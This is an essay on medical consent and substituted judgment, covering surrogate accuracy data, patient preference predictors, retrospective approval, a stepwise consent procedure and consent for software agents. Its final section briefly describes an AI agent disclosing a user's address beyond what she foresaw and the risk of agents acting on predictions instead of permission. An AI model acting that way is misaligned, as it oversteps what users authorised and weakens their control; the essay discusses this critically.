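1. If the patient left an advance directive that covers the situation, they follow it.
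2. If she didn't, a surrogate (someone authorised to decide for her) tries to decide as she would have decided with capacity, going by her values and past choices. This is substituted judgment.
3. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, or she has never had capacity, the surrogate decides by what would be good for her. This is the best interests standard.

Substituted judgment began as a rule about spending an incapacitated person's money. In the early 19th century, English courts could use such a person's property only for that person's own benefit, so they couldn't help his relatives even when he would plainly have wanted to. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces how judges relaxed this restriction in cases such as *Ex parte Whitbread* (1815) by asking what the person would have wanted. American courts applied the same idea to medical treatment in the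 1970s.

In practice, substituted judgment and best interests overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes patients who have never been able to make a complicated medical decision but who care a great deal about painting, dancing or particular people. To work out what is good for them, a surrogate has to consider the treatment from their point of view. But the surrogate isn't reconstructing a choice they would have made with capacity, and may have to protect them from a wish that would destroy everything else they care about.

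### Why only the directive carries her consent

Being sure that a person would have consented doesn't mean that they did. Similarly, a man who would certainly have left his house to his niece, but who never made a will, hasn't left it to her. Suppose one woman has signed a refusal of dialysis, and another would have signed the same form if anyone had shown it to her. Only the first woman has refused dialysis, even if their doctors are equally sure what each of them thinks about it.

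*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) quotes Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who warned against treating a directive as just very good evidence of what someone would choose. They called directives "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that making one is an act, like making a promise.

Appointing a surrogate is also the person's own act. If she signs a form giving her sister power over her medical care, her sister's decisions have some authority that a court-appointed stranger's would lack. But she has consented to her sister making the decisions, and may never have thought about the operation her sister agrees to.

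Similarly, Australian Emergency Law (2021) explains that paramedics treating an unconscious patient have to rely on the doctrine of necessity, although people often say she has given "implied consent". A man who queues for a vaccination and watches the people in front roll up their sleeves implies by his behaviour that he agrees to the injection, but an unconscious patient isn't doing anything that could imply agreement.

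### Whether hypothetical consent counts for anything

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) sets out two reasons to doubt the natural view that giving an unconscious patient a blood transfusion is permissible partly because the patient would have agreed to it.

The simpler one is that hypothetical consent is not consent. Giving consent means using a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. If you are thirsty and there is no water, it doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances.

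Enoch also worries that hypothetical consent may add nothing to the justification for treatment. The patient would have agreed to the transfusion because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about. Those already seem to be good reasons to give her the blood. If the transfusion is permissible because she would consent, and she would consent because of those reasons, then it is permissible because of those reasons, and her hypothetical consent seems only to follow from them.

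Enoch answers by imagining a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who opposes transfusions on religious grounds. Neither patient has consented or refused, and we can suppose that survival would be equally good for both. Still, giving blood to one seems morally different from giving it to the other. The obvious way to describe the difference is that the first patient would have agreed and the second wouldn't.

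He then shows where the by-product argument goes wrong. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. A biologist may explain what the substance does in a cell better by citing its solubility than by describing its particular structure, because any of the other structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, a patient might agree to a transfusion because she fears death, trusts doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If it would be permissible to treat her whichever of these was her reason, then the fact that she would agree is part of what justifies treating her.

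This reply works better when the hypothetical condition leaves the person's values as they are, as in "she would agree if she were awake." Saying "she would agree if she were rational" can be a way of saying that there are good reasons to agree, and Enoch concedes that his reply may fail in that case. Someone who wants to override a refusal can nearly always say that a rational person would have accepted.

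Enoch thinks people who care about autonomy have two separate concerns. One is sovereignty, or having the final say over what happens to you. The other is nonalienation, or whether what happens to you fits your deepest commitments. He concludes that hypothetical consent can address nonalienation but not sovereignty. So a surrogate who refuses blood on behalf of the Christian Scientist keeps her life in line with her faith, although she has had no say in the matter. That seems the right account of what substituted judgment can achieve.

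It also suggests that surrogates shouldn't try to copy the patient's decision in every detail. Phillips and Wendler imagine an unconscious man who needs intravenous antibiotics and who always avoided needles. Following "decide as he would have decided" literally may mean letting the infection spread. On their "endorsed life" reading, the surrogate asks which option best promotes the life he valued. If he avoided needles because he valued a life without them, that is a reason to refuse, but if he had a phobia that he regarded as a nuisance, he should probably have the antibiotics. A surrogate might classify any choice she dislikes as one of his mistakes, so she should have evidence that he saw it as a mistake himself.

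### How well surrogates predict

Because an unconscious patient can't say what she wants, researchers test how well surrogates predict patients' choices by asking people with capacity what they would choose in an imagined illness, and separately asking their surrogates to predict the answer. In one such scenario, a major stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, with recovery unlikely after several months, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

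In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. The surrogates predicted the patients' preferences correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates picked by patients were no more accurate than next of kin chosen by law, nor were surrogates who had discussed the patients' preferences with them more accurate than those who hadn't.

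Newer work has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) found a median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. Two of the older studies it covers found that surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient talk about her preferences or values. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, concludes from the wider research that neither conversations nor formal planning reliably improves accuracy.

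These percentages can make surrogates look more perceptive than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013), researchers asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, the surrogates predicted correctly in 96% of cases. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right in 97.5% of cases. Across the four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was never above 0.18.

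When they make real decisions, many surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* (2025) reports that Americans who imagined acting as a proxy often went by quality of life, or by their own values and experience, instead of what the patient had said she wanted. Some of these people were presumably being kind, but they were using best interests, or their own preferences, where the standard order requires them to use the patient's preferences.

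### Predicting from people like her

If relatives guess wrong a third of the time, statistics might do better. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), a paper by the same researchers, describes how this could work. In its example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease gets pneumonia. His doctor enters his condition and characteristics into a computer, which looks up what similar people say they would want. If 90% of them would refuse antibiotics, he probably would too.

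They had no such database, so they tested a much cruder rule. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. The rule used no information about who the patient was, yet it was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates facing the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than the average in their review, so the surrogates did better than 68%.

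In 2014, Annette Rid and Wendler developed the idea into a "patient preference predictor", which would use large surveys to link people's treatment choices to facts such as age, sex, education and religion. They suggested that doctors could treat its prediction as one topic to discuss with the family, as a default unless the surrogate objected, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

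Researchers have since built one with machine learning. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographics, another on information that medical records would probably contain, and a third on more detailed information about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

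That is roughly what surrogates achieve across the literature, on a single question about a familiar procedure. Like the stroke figures, it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of people said yes. It would be a good result if opinion were evenly split, but a poor one if 70% of people wanted resuscitation.

The preferences may also rest on a mistake. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimated how many people survive resuscitation were more likely to want it. A predictor that learns from their answers will reproduce the effects of this error, and the patient can no longer have the five-minute conversation in which a doctor could have corrected it.

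### Predicting from her own writings

Critics objected that a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on what other people of her age and religion want. Brian Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised predictor. Developers would take a large language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text to predict the next word, and train it further on the patient's own emails, blog posts and perhaps medical records. Her family could then ask it what she would have wanted.

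Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They cite the Swiss results as encouraging, but even the most personal of the Swiss models used survey answers rather than the participants' own writing. They also cite a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in which a language model predicted people's attitudes from interviews with "about 85%" accuracy. That figure means the model matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later, not that it was right 85% of the time. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that Park and colleagues gave the model each interview transcript as input, whereas Earp and colleagues want to retrain a model on years of writing.

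Marchegiani's main objection is that if a patient's writings show what she wanted, her family should read them, and if they don't, the model will fill the gap with what people in general tend to say. It will do this in her style, so her family may think they are hearing from her. Training also removes the context of a remark, such as whether she was joking and whom she was talking to. Marchegiani would instead use a search tool that finds relevant passages and shows them word for word, with dates and sources, and leave the family and doctors to weigh them.

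An example from Earp and colleagues gives her some support. They imagine the predictor's output including a summary of a 1990 email in which John wrote to Jack about his father's stroke and said he would never want to be kept alive in that state. Most families would want to read the email itself before relying on that summary.

The dilemma leaves out one possibility, though. A patient may never have mentioned ventilators but have left hundreds of small signs of how she felt about risk, dependence and her body. No single sign would be worth showing to her family, but a model might learn something from all of them together. It isn't yet known whether a model can do this, but researchers could test it by comparing the model's predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity.

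### Correct, and still not her decision

If a predictor were right 99% of the time about what a person would choose, its output would be excellent evidence, and a surrogate would need a very good reason to ignore it. But the prediction still wouldn't be consent, just as a shop that could predict with 99% accuracy which books you were going to buy couldn't charge you for them before you ordered them.

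*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates two parts of substituted judgment, the question of what the patient would have decided and the claim that people ought to act on the answer. Better predictions help only with the first. Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors could help when a patient has left no guidance. The two groups disagree mostly about where to put the effort, since Funer and Hempeler would rather use the technology to help people write directives.

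The two projects can be combined. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that a predictor could draft a directive for a person to correct and approve while she still has capacity. Once she has understood and signed it, the directive states her own decision, even if a program wrote every word. People could also say in a directive that they want their doctors to follow a predictor, or that they don't want anyone to use one.

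In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using tools that predict a patient's preferences, but they thought surrogates should determine how decisions were made. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided based on the patient's best interests. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

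Checking a prediction about a real patient is very difficult. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her. If they treat her and she recovers, Earp and colleagues point out that her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because the illness or the treatment may have changed her. For the same reason, a patient's later thanks may not show that forcing treatment on her was right.

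### The "thank you" argument

Alan Stone, an American psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, proposed what he called the "thank you" theory of compulsory treatment in *Mental Health and Law* (1975). He thought the law should allow people to be detained because they had an illness that treatment could relieve, rather than because a psychiatrist predicted that they would be dangerous. A court would have to find that the patient had a reliably diagnosed severe illness, that she faced major distress without treatment, that effective treatment was available, that the illness impaired her ability to decide whether to accept it, and that a reasonable person would accept it. Stone expected that a patient who met these conditions would be grateful once she was better.

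Stone's conditions are meant to identify in advance the patients who would later give thanks. Researchers can test this prediction by asking people whether they give retrospective approval, meaning a later statement that what was done to them was right.

### What patients say afterwards

William Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 psychiatric patients in the United States within two days of admission, and 267 of them again four to eight weeks after discharge. Of those who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 52% now said that they had needed it. Only 5% of those who had originally thought they needed hospital later decided that they hadn't. But patients who had felt coerced still felt that way, and didn't seem grateful, even when they had come to think that they had needed to be there.

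Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009) studied 1,570 people admitted involuntarily to hospitals in England. They interviewed 778 in the first week and 396 of these a year later, when 40% thought their admission had been justified. In a 2010 study of 11 European countries, Priebe and colleagues interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients at the start and 1,613 after three months. The share who then thought their admission had been right ranged from 46% to 86% across countries.

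Gareth Owen and colleagues (2009) followed psychiatric inpatients in London who had lacked capacity to decide about treatment, and asked those who regained it what they thought of the decisions others had made for them. Of these patients, 83% approved. The group was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 66% to 93%.

The gap between 40% and 83% arises partly because the researchers asked different people different questions. Owen's figure excludes patients who hadn't regained capacity and includes some who had not resisted treatment. It may be the best guide to what someone who loses capacity and recovers it will say. Priebe's English figure is a better guide to how people feel about having been detained. "I needed to be in hospital", "they were entitled to put me there" and "thank you" are also three different statements, and Gardner's patients often said they had needed to be in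 hospital without expressing gratitude.

People who dropped out could change the results a great deal. About 158 people in Priebe's English study approved after a year. The approval rate among the original 1,570 would be 10% if everyone the researchers didn't reach had disapproved, and 85% if they had all approved. Neither extreme is likely. Someone who is furious with a hospital has an obvious reason not to talk to researchers about it, and people who have killed themselves or become too ill to be interviewed are also missing from the sample. Others may have recovered, gone back to work and stopped answering letters, so leaving out the missing patients could make approval look either higher or lower than it was.

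### Whether approval can justify what happened

If a patient was refusing an injection when the nurse gave it, she can't give permission for it afterwards, even by sincerely thanking the nurse. She can still give up her complaint, much as you might tell a neighbour who took your car without asking that you don't mind.

The law sometimes lets people authorise things after the event. If an agent buys a painting for a collector without permission, the collector can usually ratify the purchase, and the courts will treat it as authorised from the start. Backdating the permission is harmless here because the courts are only deciding who owns the painting and who has to pay for it. Ratifying an injection might similarly settle whether the patient can sue, but she was still held down against her will.

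A worse problem is that the treatment may have produced the approval. Imagine a drug whose only effect is to make people grateful for having been given it. Their gratitude would be no reason to force it on anyone. Real psychiatric drugs aren't like that, but patients have ordinary motives for approving. They may want to go home, they may need the same doctors next month, and it is painful to believe that you went through something terrible for nothing.

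Approval after treatment can still be worth something, even if the treatment caused it. A man may see that he needed glasses only once he is wearing them, and his opinion is better for it. The value of a patient's approval depends on whether she would have given it even if the treatment had been a mistake. Her approval is stronger evidence if she can explain it in terms of things she cared about before she fell ill, if she criticises some of what the staff did, and if she still holds the same view a year later, when she no longer depends on them. It also helps if she had said something similar before the episode.

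In *Ulysses revisited*, Hallich (2024) gives later approval a much larger role. He holds that a self-binding directive justifies doctors in using compulsory treatment and protects them from blame, but doesn't settle whether treating the patient is right. That depends on whether she consents to it in retrospect. Doctors who follow a valid directive may therefore be justified and still turn out to have acted wrongly. If they don't follow it and she is later glad they didn't, they turn out to have acted rightly. Hallich concludes that these directives should not be morally or legally binding.

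Similarly, you can have every reason to think your friend will enjoy a surprise party, and it can still turn out to have been a bad idea because she hated it. Hallich's view also makes the patient the judge of what others did to her, and it reminds doctors that being allowed to use force doesn't mean they have to.

But the view gives strange results when a patient's opinion depends on what the doctors do. If she would be glad of the treatment if they gave it and glad to have avoided it if they didn't, either choice would be right, and if she would be angry either way, both would be wrong. She may also approve at first and disapprove three months later, and it is hard to believe that the treatment was right only for those three months. And she may die before recovering, without ever approving or disapproving.

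Her later opinion is more plausibly evidence about whether the doctors acted well than something that makes their action right or wrong. They had to decide on the day, and could use only an estimate of what she would say. Hallich's distinction between justified and right allows for this, but gives them little to base that estimate on except the directive and what she said after earlier episodes.

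### Using approval for the next episode

Retrospective approval is useful when an illness is likely to come back, as many severe psychiatric illnesses do. A patient who has been through compulsory treatment now knows what it is like. Someone outside the treating team should ask her about it some weeks after she goes home, and again later. The questions should cover each part of the treatment separately, because she may think that the admission saved her job but that the injection was unnecessary.

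If a patient has approved, after each of two episodes, of being treated against her will, her doctors have better evidence of what she would want in a third than any study of other patients can give them. That evidence supports a substituted judgment, but it isn't her consent. Thanking them in March doesn't authorize them to do it again in November, and she may have been grateful because she thought it would never happen again.

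A patient can turn her later view of the treatment into a decision about future care by writing it down while she has capacity. If she says she was glad to be in hospital but the staff should have offered her tablets, her advance directive can agree to admission if the same warning signs appear and refuse the injection. If she says the whole thing was wrong, her doctors should help her write that down too, and ask her what they should have done instead.

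## Writing the test as rules

A nurse, a security guard and a computer program could all use the same written procedure to decide whether a person has consented, if given the right facts. The result shows only whether they have the person's own consent, not whether they should act.

### The procedure

The acting party starts by writing down:

- the proposed act, which must be something they would do to the person, such as injecting her or keeping her tied up, because leaving her alone needs no permission
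- every statement she has made about it, including gestures, with its date, what it covers, when it expires and any clause about how she can revoke it
- whether she had capacity, what she knew and who was putting pressure on her at each of those dates

The result is *consent holds*, *consent refused* or *no consent either way*. If there is no consent either way, acting requires another justification, such as an emergency, a legal power or her best interests.

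1. Set aside any statement that doesn't cover the proposed act.
2. Ask whether she can decide about this act now. If she can't but soon will, and the act can wait, then wait and start again. If it can't wait, go to step 5.
3. If she can decide, ask whether anyone is forcing her answer. If nobody is, tell her what she needs to know and ask her. If she says yes, *consent holds*. If she says no, the result is *consent refused*, whatever she said before.
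4. If someone is forcing her to say no, the result is *consent refused* unless she says otherwise in private. If someone is forcing her to say yes, ask whether she sincerely wants the act done, given a threat that the acting party can't remove. If she does, *consent holds*. If she only needs to say the words, or nobody can tell, ignore her yes and go to step 5.
5. Find the latest statement she made with capacity and without disqualifying pressure. If it was an agreement, she must also have known what she was agreeing to. Check that it fits the present circumstances, that it hasn't expired and that she hasn't undone it. If a refusal passes, the result is *consent refused*. If an agreement passes, go to step 6. If nothing passes, there is *no consent either way*.
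6. Check whether she is objecting now, in words or by her behaviour. If she isn't, *consent holds*. If she is, *consent holds* only if her agreement told others to go ahead despite objections of this kind. Otherwise there is *no consent either way*.

Someone without capacity can therefore stop an act she had agreed to, but can't authorise a new one. This follows Sun's argument that withdrawing consent should be easier than giving it. On Poole's reading of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, what the person says without capacity can also undo an earlier refusal at step 5. That would leave neither consent nor a refusal, and someone would have to decide what was best for her.

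### Six cases

The patient who agreed on Monday to an operation is under anaesthetic on Tuesday and can't decide. Her agreement was free and informed, it covers the repair, and she isn't objecting, so *consent holds*. If the surgeon finds a second problem, her agreement doesn't cover it, and there is *no consent either way*. He may still repair it if she would otherwise die, but he should record that he acted in an emergency. Philosophers hardly disagree about this case. Only extending the Canadian rule about sex to surgery would change the result for the first repair.

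For Ulysses, the proposed act is keeping him tied to the mast. If the song has driven him mad, he can't decide, and because he told the crew in advance to ignore his begging, *consent holds*. Sun's view would give *no consent either way*, because Ulysses is refusing now, but Sun could still think the crew should keep him tied up. Hallich would add that nobody can know whether the crew acted rightly until Ulysses gives his opinion afterwards. The Subtle Sirens leave him sane, and nobody is threatening him, so his plea to go free ends the test at step 3 with *consent refused*. Dougherty would agree, but most of the philosophers who voted on the case would not.

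The woman with dementia earlier asked for a doctor to end her life, and now pulls her arm away from the needle. She can't decide, and her request didn't cover what to do if she resisted, so there is *no consent either way*. The doctor would need some other reason to kill her, and it is hard to think of a good one while she enjoys the garden. Dworkin would give her earlier convictions much more authority. Someone who thinks dementia has produced a new individual would set the request aside at step 1 because, on that view, a different person made it.

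If she had written that the doctor should ignore any struggling, the procedure would return *consent holds*. I think a hospital should add an exception here, like Quebec's rule that a patient's refusal stops the doctor even if she lacks capacity. The exception would disappoint a few people who really did want the doctor to go ahead, but it is justified because killing someone while she fights back is so bad and a mistake about what she wants can't be undone.

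Margo refused treatment in advance, so the result for antibiotics is *consent refused*. Dresser and Vogelstein can accept that she refused but would still want doctors to save her, because they don't think she should lose a happy life over a refusal she no longer understands. The procedure can't settle this dispute about how much her decision should count.

The woman with the teapot can decide, but a bully is forcing her answer. She sincerely wants the bystander to smash the teapot, and he can't stop the bully, so the result is *consent holds*. Gerver and Kiener would agree if the bystander treats her properly. If the threat is strong enough to control her decision, Millum would say her consent isn't valid but smashing the teapot is a reasonable joint decision. Bajaj and Tomlin's view doesn't fit any of the three results, because they think her consent can be partly valid, but they would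 still let the bystander smash the teapot.

Captain Ahab is lucid and under no threat when he begs the sailors not to burn his stump, so the result is *consent refused*. A defender of the sailors could argue that terror of the iron has temporarily taken away his capacity. Since he left no earlier instruction, the result would then be *no consent either way*, and the sailors would have to justify the burning on the ground that it would save his life.

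### Following the rule and defeating its purpose

Suppose a hospital tells its staff to act only with the patient's own consent. Staff who are determined to treat someone can appear to follow this rule and still do what they want.

Staff can get around a patient's refusal by declaring her incapable. If she agreed to surgery last week and refuses today, failing a capacity test takes her past step 3 and back towards last week's agreement. Staff can do this without lying, because assessors disagree about borderline patients and staff can ask for an assessment when they dislike her answer. The assessor should therefore come from outside the team that wants to operate, and should not know what that team concluded. The hospital should also count how often its staff question the capacity of patients who say yes. If they almost never do, they are probably using the test to override refusals.

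Another method is to treat an old consent as valid forever. If 30% of people changed their minds every two years and nobody changed back, only about 17% would still hold the same view after ten years. The true figure is probably higher, because some people never waver, but a ten-year-old signature is still poor evidence of what someone wants. Permissions should therefore have expiry dates. Refusals shouldn't expire unless the person chose a date, because she would then be exposed to something she rejected, whereas she is left alone when a permission expires. An expiry date can fall in the middle of an illness that a self-binding directive was meant to cover. The person could avoid this by writing that the directive stays in force until she recovers from any episode that began before the date.

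Staff can also pressure her into agreeing by asking repeatedly, sending in the most persuasive relative, or cancelling her visits when she refuses. Someone who gains nothing from her answer should talk to her alone, ask her what she thinks would happen if she said no, and record every answer she has given, including any refusals before she agreed.

Finally, they can predict her consent. A program might report a 95% chance that an unconscious patient would accept a treatment, and a doctor might then tick the box for consent. The hospital should ban recording a prediction as consent, however accurate the program is. Predictions can help a surrogate once the procedure has returned *no consent either way*, but they don't belong in the list of things the patient has said.

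An emergency may leave no time for these safeguards. Staff should then be able to record openly that they acted without consent, and why, so that someone can review the decision. If the hospital accepts consent as the only justification for treatment, its staff will learn to describe everything as consent. HL's hospital, for example, could rely on his being "compliant".

### A rule for doubt

The procedure assumes that the acting party can answer each question, but often they can only estimate how likely each answer is. Suppose a woman validly chose to accept treatment but now refuses it. She may or may not have capacity, and the decision can't wait.

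Let *p* be the probability that her present refusal is a valid decision. Let *F* be the cost of failing her earlier choice when that choice should have governed, and *O* the cost of overriding a valid refusal. If the doctors override her, they make a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pO*. If they respect her refusal, they make a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Overriding has the lower expected cost when

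*pO* < (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as *p* < *F*/(*F* + *O*).

If overriding a valid refusal is nine times as bad as failing a valid earlier choice, the limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the earlier example of a capacity test that is right 90% of the time, 14% of the patients who failed it could decide, so one failed test isn't enough. It would be enough only if *O* were less than six times *F*. A second, fully independent test would reduce the 14% to about 2%, well under the limit. But if only one refusing patient in ten lacks capacity, half of those who fail a single test can decide, and even two independent failures leave a probability of exactly 10%, so the doctors would still have to respect the refusal.

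The limit should be lower if treating her means using force. Holding her down would frighten her whether or not she has capacity, so overriding her does further harm, *R*, even when her refusal isn't valid. The rule becomes *p* < (*F* − *R*)/(*F* + *O*). If *R* is half of *F*, and *O* is still nine times *F*, the limit falls from 10% to 5%. If *R* is as large as *F*, the doctors should never override her. Doubt about the earlier choice also lowers the limit. If there is only an even chance that it was valid, *F* counts for half as much, and the limit is about 5% even without counting *R*.

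One objection is that a right to refuse should not be weighed against other interests. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) describes a Kantian view on which respecting people as ends in themselves rules out trading off some of their interests on a single scale. JEREMY, a program that Anderson, Anderson and Armen built and described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), illustrates this concern. It adds up everyone's pleasure and displeasure, multiplying an intensity from −2 to 2 by a likelihood of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Suppose forcing treatment on a patient would very likely displease her greatly, scoring −1.6, and would very likely please three relatives somewhat, scoring 0.8 each. The relatives' pleasure outweighs her displeasure by 2.4 to 1.6, so JEREMY would favor forcing treatment. Anderson and colleagues rejected this approach, partly because it can permit violating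 people's rights.

The rule for doubt differs from JEREMY in two ways. First, it weighs the chance of being wrong about whether a refusal is valid. If the doctors are certain the refusal is valid, *p* is 1 and they may never override it, however large *F* is. Second, *F* should include only what the patient loses when others don't follow her own earlier choice, so her relatives' relief and the hospital's bills don't count.

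The objection still applies when *F* is very large. If the doctors decide that a death is 99 times as bad as overriding a refusal, the limit rises to 99%, and they could force treatment on a woman who is almost certainly able to refuse it. This is an extreme version of the sliding scale of capacity. To prevent it, the rule should also require *p* to be below 50%, because the law presumes that she has capacity unless the evidence makes incapacity more likely than not. The formula could then require stronger evidence of incapacity than the law does, but not weaker evidence.

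A strict Kantian may still reject even an 8% chance of violating someone's right. But the doctors can't avoid all risk of wronging her, since leaving her untreated may go against a choice she made when she was well. The bigger practical problem is that nobody can measure *F* and *O*, and a doctor who chooses the numbers at the bedside can get any answer he wants. The patient should choose the ratio in her directive if she can, and otherwise the hospital should set it before it knows which patient is refusing.

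### People who act for a principal

Agency law governs agents who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and under her control. The American Law Institute summarised the American version in its Restatement of Agency. Under the sections in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a principal can revoke an agent's authority even if they had agreed that she could not. The agent's authority also ends once circumstances should lead him to conclude that she would no longer agree to what he is doing.

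This last rule uses a prediction about the principal only as a reason to stop. Being sure that she would love him to sell her house doesn't give an agent the authority to sell it. Hospitals could use preference predictors in the same way. If a program predicts that an unconscious patient would now reject something she once agreed to, her doctors should recheck whether her agreement fits the circumstances.

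Under the 2010 text of the California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency*, an ordinary agent's authority ends if the principal dies or loses the capacity to make contracts. Ending it at incapacity protects the principal from an agent she can no longer supervise, but it also removes the agent when she most needs help. Legislatures therefore let people create durable powers of attorney, which survive incapacity. Under Utah Code's *Power of attorney is durable* (2024) and N.Y. General Obligations Law's *Power of attorney not affected by incapacity*, a power of attorney is durable unless it expressly provides that incapacity ends it.

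These defaults matter because many people sign without thinking about incapacity. It makes sense for a power to be durable by default when it covers paying bills, since somebody has to pay them and a court can examine the accounts later. Durability would be a worse default for permission to use force. Someone who wants others to overrule her should have to say so explicitly, so step 6 requires a clause about objections.

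The California rule also protects outsiders who deal in good faith with an agent, not knowing that he has lost his authority. The deal still binds the principal or her heirs. That is a reasonable way to allocate financial losses, but it shouldn't apply to anyone's body, because a surgeon who hasn't heard that his patient withdrew her consent is still operating without it, even though he may be blameless.

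### A program that learned from four cases

After JEREMY, Anderson and colleagues built MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors when a competent adult refuses recommended treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Users score each option from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Forcing treatment is never an option, so the only possible autonomy scores are −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous and +2 for accepting one that is.

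The designers trained it on four cases where they thought ethicists agreed about the answer:

- A man refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should accept this.
- A man with a passing virus refuses a drug that would only ease his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours about it. The doctor should accept this too, since so little is at stake.
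- A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The doctor should try again.
- A man with a large growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery, apparently because he is depressed. The doctor should try again.

The program compared the scores of the two options in each case and searched for a rule that fitted all four verdicts. Under the rule it found, the doctor should try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to avoidable harm or lose a major improvement in the patient's quality of life. Otherwise the doctor should accept. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy make 18 possible cases. By my count, the doctor should accept in 11 and try again in 7 under this rule.

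Four examples were enough largely because the user has already made the difficult judgments. The program assumes that the patient is competent, and the user has to enter whether his decision is fully autonomous. If the user says it is, the program always advises accepting the refusal. A doctor who can't believe that anyone would die for a religious rule could enter +1 instead of +2 for the man refusing antibiotics, and the advice would change to "try again". The designers' criteria make this easier, because a decision can fall short of full autonomy if it rests on irrational values that will probably change, and a doctor could say that about a great many young people.

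A single score for autonomy also hides differences that affect what to do next. The man who believed the rumours needs accurate information, while the man with cancer may not have capacity, since he can't apply what the doctors tell him to his own case. If a relative were threatening either man, he would need a private conversation. The numbered procedure therefore covers information, capacity and pressure separately.

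Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the program can learn only where experts agree. Experts disagree about the woman with dementia, so training a program on either Dworkin's or Dresser's verdicts would produce that expert's theory.

### Consent for software that acts for people

Courts usually examine consent after someone complains. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, asks how software could check for it before acting. In his example, an assistant program posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Posting the picture affects her friends too, so the program should get their consent as well as Alice's.

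Under Singh's criteria for consent, the person must communicate it without coercion, be mentally fit, pay attention and have true and complete beliefs. She must also meet legal conditions such as a minimum age, and the recipient must not mislead her or hold her in their power. An unmet criterion is a useful warning sign, but strictly requiring all of them would rule out too much valid consent. No patient has complete beliefs about an operation. The woman with the teapot is acting under coercion, and the prisoner in *Freeman v Home Office* was in the power of a prison doctor, but both can give valid consent.

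He also criticises notice and choice, the standard practice in computing, in which a company discloses what it will do with people's data and asks them to agree. People click "accept" because the terms are complicated and they can't negotiate them. The company then has the dated record of agreement that the numbered procedure requires, but the record is poor evidence that anyone made an informed choice.

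AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make this worse. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts held that March. It describes an agent that gives the user's address to a restaurant while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address. The user agreed to the task without thinking about all the disclosures it might involve.

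Asking for permission at every step would repeat the problem of cookie banners, which people click away out of habit. Jenkins and colleagues mention that agents could learn what users want and ask only when they depart from the expected path, though nobody knows where to set the threshold for asking. This approach can be compatible with a ban on treating predictions as consent. If a user tells an agent to book any restaurant it thinks she will like for under £40, the agent uses its prediction only to choose among things she has permitted. If it predicts that she would happily pay £90, it should ask her before booking.

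*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that users authorise particular tasks for a limited time, confirm high-risk actions separately, and be able to revoke their permission, which should also stop pending actions. Stopping these actions is surprisingly difficult because an agent may already have passed the work on to programs the user has never heard of. Unlike a patient who tells a dentist to stop, the user may be unable to see whether the work has stopped.

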